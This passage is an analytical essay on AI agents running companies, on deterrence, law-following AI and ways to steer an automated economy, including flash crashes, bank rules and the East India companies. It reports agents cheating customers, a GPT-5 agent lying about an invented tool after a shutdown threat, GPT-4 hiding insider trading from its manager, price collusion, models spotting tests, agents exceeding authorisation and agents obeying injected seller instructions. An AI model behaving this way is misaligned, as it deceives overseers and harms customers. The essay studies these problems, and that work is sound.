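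In 2025 Claudius gave away its stock to please customers. A year later, a related model cheated customers to protect its balance. Not every newer agent is ruthless, since Luna runs on a Claude model about as old as the one that cheated and is very reluctant to criticise anyone. The agents' instructions may explain part of the difference, as may having human colleagues who complain. An owner cannot assume that an agent told to make a profit will pursue one, or that it will stay within the law if it does.

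### Does a penalty change what an agent does?

Suppose an agent can save $3.50 by withholding a refund it owes, and the fine is $100. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the expected fine is $2, so an agent that cares only about its balance keeps the money. At 10 per cent, the expected fine is $10, and the same agent pays the customer. Claudius would probably have sent the refund in both cases, and a customer might have persuaded it to send a second one.

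Deterrence therefore works only on an agent that values the money in its account. Salib and Goldstein's game and Arbel and colleagues' A-corps also depend on such agents. The agents in the real shops have mostly not acted as if they valued their money, possibly because they had no goals of their own that it would help them achieve.

Researchers have published few experiments that vary the penalty an AI agent faces. One of the closest examples from a business setting is an exchange in Andon Labs' report. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When a founder questioned it, the agent invented a name and technical details for the tool. He then told it that lying could lead to a switch to a different model, intense monitoring or permanent shutdown. The agent agreed to stop using the tool and moved on to the next order, but never admitted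 that the tool did not exist.

The threat came with a direct accusation, so nobody can tell which one changed the agent's behaviour. The exchange still illustrates a familiar problem with penalties, because the agent dropped the conduct that had attracted attention but kept up the lie.

A 2026 experiment on price-fixing, *Institutional AI* by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, is more systematic. AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated market, choosing how much each firm produced. Firms that hold back output together can raise prices at their customers' expense. The experiment had 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. The first had no rule against collusion, the second had a written ban, and the third had a monitoring system that looked for evidence of coordination and imposed sanctions from a published list.

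Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without a rule and in 5.6 per cent with monitoring and sanctions. The written rule alone made no reliable difference. This is the best available evidence that AI agents respond to enforcement, and it counts against relying on an instruction to obey the law. However, the third set of rules combined detection, sanctions and a way for offenders to regain good standing. The experiment cannot show whether a larger fine would have deterred more collusion or a small one would have been enough. Detection was also much more reliable than in real competition enforcement, where authorities can rarely read every message.

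An older experiment did vary the risk of being caught. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform, and gave it a tip that it could identify as illegal to use. It usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, but it did so less often when the researchers told it that detection was more likely. The finding may not apply to an agent with money that a court can take, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and the risk of being caught existed only in its instructions.

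Researchers could easily design a better test by running the same simulated vending business hundreds of times, offering the agent the same chance to keep a refund, and changing only the fine and the probability of detection. If the agent cheated less as the expected fine rose, a legislature could begin to estimate how large fines need to be. If it cheated equally often at every level, or never cheated, fines on the company would have to influence its owners instead.

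### AI that obeys the law without a price

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes an alternative to deterrence. It argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for order it, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agent would still be loyal to its owner, but only within the law. In the refund example, it would pay because it owes the money, regardless of the chance of detection.

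The proposal would help most where deterrence is weakest, such as in a company close to insolvency. An AI manager that follows the law for its own sake should behave the same there as in a healthy company. Like some human staff, it would also refuse to help an owner hide a defect.

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents bear legal duties directly, without necessarily giving them rights. They cite the invention of corporate personhood as an earlier case in which lawyers changed their view of who can have duties. Salib and Goldstein propose nearly the reverse, relying on rights to give an AI something to lose. If an agent had duties but no property, someone else would still have to pay any damages.

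Older ideas of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, which is hopeless for a standard such as "reasonable care". Current models can read the statutes themselves, but the onion contract suggests that this solves only part of the problem. Claudius and Cash dropped the deal as soon as someone cited the law, but neither had checked the law beforehand. A law-following agent also needs to recognise when a legal question arises among hundreds of ordinary purchases.

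A cautious agent might also lose its owner money by refusing lawful business whenever a rule was unclear. The owner could then switch to a less scrupulous model, unless the law required every AI-run company to use an agent that had passed a test. The test would have to detect models that behave well because they know they are being tested, which is a particular worry because Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

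The written rule in the price-fixing experiment was also only an instruction, given to a model already trained for other purposes. Its failure is a reason to doubt that a company can make its agent obey the law merely by telling it to, but it is weaker evidence about models trained to obey the law from the start. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the two approaches in a business where breaking the law is profitable, so the case for law-following AI rests more on argument than on results.

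Even a well-trained agent will sometimes break the law, and someone will have to pay when it does. In 2026 AI agents from several laboratories acted outside their authorisation. A rule that made owners liable only for what they had authorised would therefore leave some victims without compensation. Employers' liability, which the New Technologies Formation would extend to machines, can cover staff who disobey instructions, so it would suit these cases better and give owners a reason to choose reliable agents.

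These events also make it much harder for a defendant in a negligence case to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm from an agent that exceeded its instructions. Under Delaware's draft, a creditor could argue that an owner who gave an agent wide access and never read its records should have known that the AIC was doing business outside its stated purpose, and so had lost the liability protection.

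## Whether people can steer an economy that no one commands

Even if every AI manager obeyed the law, an economy of AI-run companies could still crash, or grow in a direction that nobody wanted. According to the biosphere argument, people could change the conditions in which the companies operate but could not direct the economy itself. The argument assumes that such an economy would have no centre, but some economists expect AI to put most decisions in the hands of a few very large firms.

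### Many companies or a few?

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for leaving economic decisions to many people. He argued that no planner could run an economy well because the knowledge needed is scattered among everyone who takes part. A haulier knows which lorry will come back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what her regular customers like. Much of this knowledge is out of date within hours or hard to put into words, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it must make the decisions.

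Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case in two ways. First, it turns local knowledge into data that a firm can send anywhere. Walmart's head office can now learn from its tills what only the shopkeeper used to know. Second, AI lets a head office consider far more information at once than human managers can.

Their model compares two ways of owning a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood wants, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. A headquarters that owns all the cafés can make their decisions fit together. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, local ownership produces more. Once headquarters can copy that knowledge, central ownership produces more whenever

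λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that headquarters can track. λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could get without headquarters. With ten cafés and α at 0.5, λ must be at least about 8 if headquarters can track only two cafés, but only about 1.6 if AI lets it track all ten.

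Some firms began centralizing decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that such trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. The evidence also concerns larger firms within a market, not one firm replacing it.

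In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a Google in which copies of one AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and pool what they learn, so that the company behaves much more like a single mind. He is only 25 per cent sure that this is roughly right. Even if it is, he does not think one firm must take over the whole economy, because a firm that plans everything internally still needs an outside test of whether its plans are good, which profit and loss provide.

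Hadfield and Koh (2025) likewise observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that what stops firms growing, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seems to be human traits. They cite a model in which cheaper coordination abruptly turns an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few firms active in many industries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to forces in the other direction: a trading program beside an exchange reacts faster than a distant headquarters, even machines cannot write contracts that cover every eventuality, and competition authorities can block a merger however efficient it would be.

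The most plausible outcome is probably a mixture, with large, centrally run firms trading in a market that nobody runs. The biosphere comparison would then apply between firms but not inside them. Concentration would make it easier for a court to find someone to give orders to, since it could deal with one large firm instead of ten thousand small ones. But the orders would be harder to enforce, because a large firm has more money for lobbying and its customers have fewer alternatives if a court closes it. Dwarkesh Patel expects such a firm's shareholders to be at a severe disadvantage, since the AI chief executive would know everything about the company while they would know roughly nothing.

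Hayek thought people could influence an economy that no one commands. The Ideas Letter's *Garden, Swarm, Factory* quotes his comparison of a wise legislator to a gardener, who controls only some of the circumstances in which plants grow. Financial markets are the best available test of that idea because machines already do most of the trading.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would offer 900 in the next. If other programs then traded the same contracts back and forth and volume rose to 30,000, it would offer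 2,700, even though there were no new buyers.

The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two US financial regulators. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., while investors increasing theirs bought about 50,000. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, as Drum (2010) recounts, and the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51 as prices recovered.

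Many individual shares then had extreme price swings. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) notes that some lost almost all their value while others rose more than a thousandfold, and that some trades had been cancelled by the end of the day.

Automatic halts for the whole US stock market had existed since 1988, but they required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and the market had not fallen that far. In June 2010 the SEC approved a pause in trading of any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Two years later it approved a mechanism, described in its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, that prevents trades in a share after a sudden large move. It also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash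 Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

A halt is an order that the whole market obeys, which should be impossible if the biosphere argument is right. No person had to react within five seconds, because people had chosen the rule beforehand and software applied it. But whoever writes such a rule has to guess which danger sign to watch for, and the people who wrote the 1988 rule guessed wrong. A halt also requires trading to happen in a single place. Thousands of AI-run companies that buy from each other by private contract have no exchange to close, and the nearest equivalent would be the payment system, which everyone else uses too.

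### Price jumps faster than a chess player

Three years after the crash, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that markets had entered an "all-machine phase" in which people could no longer intervene in real time. For their evidence, set out in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they looked for moments when a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under a second and a half. They found 18,520 such moments between 2006 and 2011, about twelve per trading day.

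The pattern of these jumps changed at a duration of around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues therefore infer that only machines set prices on shorter timescales.

Their explanation is crowding, in which many traders use the same strategy and so buy or sell together. In their model, traders who react to the last *m* price movements have 2^(m+1) strategies to choose from. Fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If 1,000 traders look at the last three movements, there are only 16 strategies and about 62 traders share each one, whereas if they look at the last ten, there are 2,048 strategies and few traders share any. The typical imbalance between buyers and sellers is about √1,000, or 32 trades, when 1,000 traders decide independently, because most of their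 trades cancel out, but it can approach 1,000 when they act as a crowd.

The model also suggests a way to influence such a market without directing anyone in it. Adding traders with random strategies shrinks the jumps by a factor of up to 1.4, and adding traders who do the opposite of the most popular strategies shrinks them about tenfold. Nobody has shown that this would work in a real market, and somebody would have to pay for those opposing traders.

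Critics dispute the cause of the jumps. Braun and colleagues examined 5,529 jumps in American share prices from 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single large order moved the price by at least half a percentage point, and a person could have placed that order as easily as a program. Their data recorded time only to the nearest second, which is a serious limitation for studying events that last milliseconds.

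*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated the analysis with much finer data on 100 heavily traded shares. It found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 total fell on one day in January, during a squeeze on investors who had bet against certain shares. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened just before a jump, so the most likely cause is a brief shortage of standing orders, regardless of who is trading. The study does not rule out other causes.

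The critics have the better evidence on how a typical jump begins. But a machine can place a large order just as a person can, so the critics have shown only that a jump does not require a crowd of reacting programs, not that machines are harmless. Small jumps may also be a poor guide to large ones. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, studied occasions when many shares crashed together and found that small crashes mostly involve rarely traded shares, while large ones centre on big companies. On how long the phase has lasted, *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen jumps a day were still occurring several years later, and that many traders had stopped tracking them. People did not regain the ability to intervene, mostly because they decided they did not need it.

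### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Other automated markets go wrong slowly, and nothing alerts people to the problem. Hadfield and Koh call it a remarkable finding that independent pricing programs can learn to keep prices up, both in the laboratory and in real markets, even though competition should push prices down.

In the best-known laboratory study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other, with no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the high price, so undercutting was unprofitable. Later work by Sara Fish and colleagues found that large language models also reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how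 high those prices were.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted it. There was no published list of which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, which makes the study less certain than a direct comparison. Still, rising costs do not easily explain the pattern, because they would have affected stations whether or not their neighbours had the software.

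Researchers disagree about why this happens. Hadfield and Koh describe recent work suggesting that programs may stop experimenting too early and never discover that a lower price would win customers. The cause matters legally because competition law mostly prohibits agreements, and two programs that each learned from experience have not agreed to anything. A regulator could instead test pricing software before companies use it, or limit how often a station may change its price, without anyone having to set the price of petrol.

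### What bank regulators took from ecology

Regulators have already used ecology to try to steer one economic system. In 1972 Robert May showed mathematically that having more species and more connections does not necessarily make an ecosystem more stable, contrary to what ecologists had long assumed. In a random network of S species, where each interacts with a fraction C of the others with typical strength σ, the system is almost certainly stable only if σ√(SC) is less than 1. With σ at 0.2 and C at 0.1, the limit is 250 species. Real ecosystems are not random, so May's result drew attention to the structure that lets large ones survive.

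After the 2008 financial crisis, May worked with Andrew Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England. Their article *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011) treats banks as a network connected by loans. For example, a bank with capital of 4 might lend 20 in equal parts to four other banks. If one borrower fails and repays nothing, the bank loses 5, fails as well, and passes the loss to its own lenders. If it had divided the 20 among ten borrowers, it would have lost only 2 and survived. But each failing bank would then have hurt ten lenders instead of four, so more connections make small shocks less dangerous but can make large ones worse. With capital of 6, the bank would have survived a single borrower's failure in either case.

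Haldane and May also distinguished a diversified bank from a diverse system. If every bank spreads its money across the same mix of investments, each looks safer alone, but they all fail together. The insurer whose 1,000 drone companies run the same model has this problem.

Several rules from that period changed the structure of banking without telling any bank whom to lend to:

- Very large and well-connected banks must hold extra capital, between 1 and 3.5 per cent of their assets after an adjustment for risk.
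- Regulators can require more capital during a boom and release it in a slump.
- Many derivatives trades must go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and replaces a tangle of connections with one hub.
- Large British banks have had to separate ordinary deposits from investment banking since 2019, so that a failure in one is less likely to reach the other.

Ecology influenced these rules, but regulators also had other reasons for all of them. The rules also did not remove the need for direct orders. In March 2023 Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence even though it met the extra capital requirement, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival over a weekend. The structural rules gave officials more freedom to act, but the sale still depended on officials who knew whom to contact and had the power to make them agree.

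### Markets of AI agents

Banks and trading programs do a narrower range of things than an AI agent that can buy anything. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a town market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants and building contractors. When the shopping agents could easily find the right businesses, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers.

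Results worsened as the number of options grew. Every model strongly favoured the first acceptable offer, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better one. Some models also accepted invented credentials as real or followed instructions that a dishonest seller hid in its message.

If real agents behave this way, businesses will compete to answer first instead of improving what they sell, much as traders pay for faster cables. The market's operator could remove most of the advantage of answering first by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once. Economists have proposed the same for stock exchanges. Like the bank rules, this changes what is profitable without choosing a winner. A private company that runs a marketplace could do it immediately, but it might not want to if fast sellers pay it for access.

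Newer experiments vary the rules as well as the agents. In the 2026 price-fixing experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, monitoring and sanctions greatly reduced collusion, but a written ban did not. This suggests that people can steer a market of agents if someone watches it. Hadfield and Koh also cite research in which learning programs cooperated more when they could make formal contracts with each other. But researchers own the markets in such experiments and can switch them off, and each market has perhaps a few hundred agents. Hadfield and Koh write that few tests yet exist of how agents behave in groups, and that small differences between AI and human behaviour could grow large once many agents respond to one another.

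### Identity, licences and barriers

Hadfield and Koh start from the point that states gave people legal identities partly to govern them. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames to make people easier to tax, and in Athens only registered citizens could own land or use the courts. Today a company generally has to register in a state before it can sue there. An AI agent that needed to enforce its contracts would have the same reason to register, so the state would not have to track it down.

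Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make a registered AI agent accountable, but do not choose between them. One is to require a human or company to answer for everything the agent does. This fits poorly with existing law, which seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and it becomes harder to justify as instructions get vaguer, such as "go make $1 million". The other is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets a court can seize.

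Records of past behaviour would let agents avoid cheats without help from a court, but it isn't obvious how long the records should last. A permanent blacklist may punish an agent forever for an accident, and customers may choose a few agents with long records while better newcomers go without work. An agent might also erase or falsify its record. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down if they expect to be around for a very long time, but can sometimes survive if they expect to last only moderately long. Software can last indefinitely, so secure records matter more for agents than for people.

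Licensing would go further. Just as a doctor needs a licence to practise, an agent might need specialised training and testing before it could work in law or finance or on a power grid, and it might be allowed to trade only on approved platforms.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds the idea of a barrier between markets of AI agents and the human economy. It classifies these markets by whether people designed them and by how easily money and effects cross the barrier. Tomašev and colleagues think the default is a market that arises by itself with almost no barrier. They would prefer designed markets, in which agents might, for example, bid for computing time with equal budgets.

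A complete barrier between an agent market and the human economy would make the market useless, since nobody outside could buy what it produced. A partial barrier could still give officials time to act. If agents held credits worth $10 million and could exchange only 1 per cent of that for dollars each day, a crash or a theft among them would reach the human economy at no more than $100,000 a day, and officials could close the exchange. But agents or their owners would gain by trading outside the official exchange. States that limit the exchange of their currencies nearly always end up with a black market.

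### How states regained control of the East India companies

All these levers depend on governments acting in time. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) observes that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, and that AI's speed will leave less time to react. The Dutch and English East India companies are the most extreme test of government control so far, because their home states had given them many of the powers of a state.

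The Dutch company could wage war and make treaties, as Milei noted, and it had a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia. The English company began with little more than a trade monopoly. Later charters let it make war, mint coins and run courts, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early nineteenth century its army was larger than Britain's.

Parliament took control back in stages.

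| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Parliament lent the company £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy, and a new law gave ministers access to its reports on India |
| 1784 | A government board gained authority over how the company ruled |
| 1813 | The company lost its monopoly of trade with India, apart from tea |
| 1833 | It had to give up trading altogether and continued only as an administrator |
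| 1858 | After a large rebellion in India, the Crown took over its territory and army |
| 1874 | The company ceased to exist |

The Crown took over 93 years after the company began taxing Bengal. Parliament could intervene when the company ran short of money and had to accept conditions, and when its charter came up for renewal every twenty years. It used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take powers away from the company. Parliament moved slowly partly because many of its members held company shares.

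The Dutch state did much less. Its company remained powerful until a war with Britain in the 1780s ruined it. A new Dutch government, installed after a French invasion, took over the company in 1796, let its charter lapse at the end of 1799 and inherited its debts.

The comparison with the East India Company is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI-run companies would have no armies, but it is too hopeful in others. Parliament could question the Company's directors, who lived in London, and its officers expected to come home. The Company was also slow, since a letter to Calcutta took months. An AI-run company might have nobody to question, and it could move its business abroad in an afternoon.

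A state can regain authority over a company without giving any to the people the company affected most. British voters and ministers regained control of the East India Company, but the people of Bengal had no vote in Parliament before or after 1858. A famine under the company's rule in 1770 had killed a large part of Bengal's population.

### Which levers need a human majority

| Lever | Who has to use it | What it needs to keep working |
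|---|---|---|
| Replacing an AI manager | Owners | People with most of the votes in that company |
| New laws, taxes and bans | Legislators | People as the majority of voters, and legislators who answer to them |
| Licences, suspensions and barriers | Officials, courts and banks | People in a few key posts who are able to refuse |
| Trading halts and capital rules | Software and supervisors, under existing rules | Nobody in the moment, but people who can revise the rules |
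| Charters that expire | Nobody, until someone seeks renewal | People who will not deal with a company whose charter has ended |

People can lose a majority of ownership more easily than any other majority, because shares are for sale and an ownerless company can keep buying them. A legislature could slow this by giving shares more votes when people hold them. If people held 10 per cent of a company's shares with ten votes each, and AI-run companies held the rest with one vote each, people would have about 53 per cent of the votes. People would still need to know enough to use those votes, the difficulty Dwarkesh Patel identifies.

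The human majority among voters is much safer, since it lasts until a legislature gives AI systems the vote. But people can lose influence over policy even while they hold that majority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. They add that firms whose AI selects what people read would gain another means of influence. If a handful of companies paid for most campaigns and wrote most of the news, even an entirely human electorate might never vote to restrain them.

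A single official can intervene in an economy. One person at an exchange can stop trading, and one judge can freeze an account. People can use these powers quickly but could also lose them easily, because a government could automate the official's job to save money without changing the rules. If the supervisor's software ran on the same AI model as the companies it supervised, it might overlook the same faults they do.

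An expiry date requires the least action from people, because the company's powers end unless a majority acts to renew them. Under Delaware's draft, the whole Act would lapse after 36 months. A repeal needs a majority willing to act against companies that may by then be rich and useful. But after the expiry date, banks still have to close the company's accounts, and land registries have to stop recording its purchases. If AI agents do those jobs too, someone must first make sure that they check the date.
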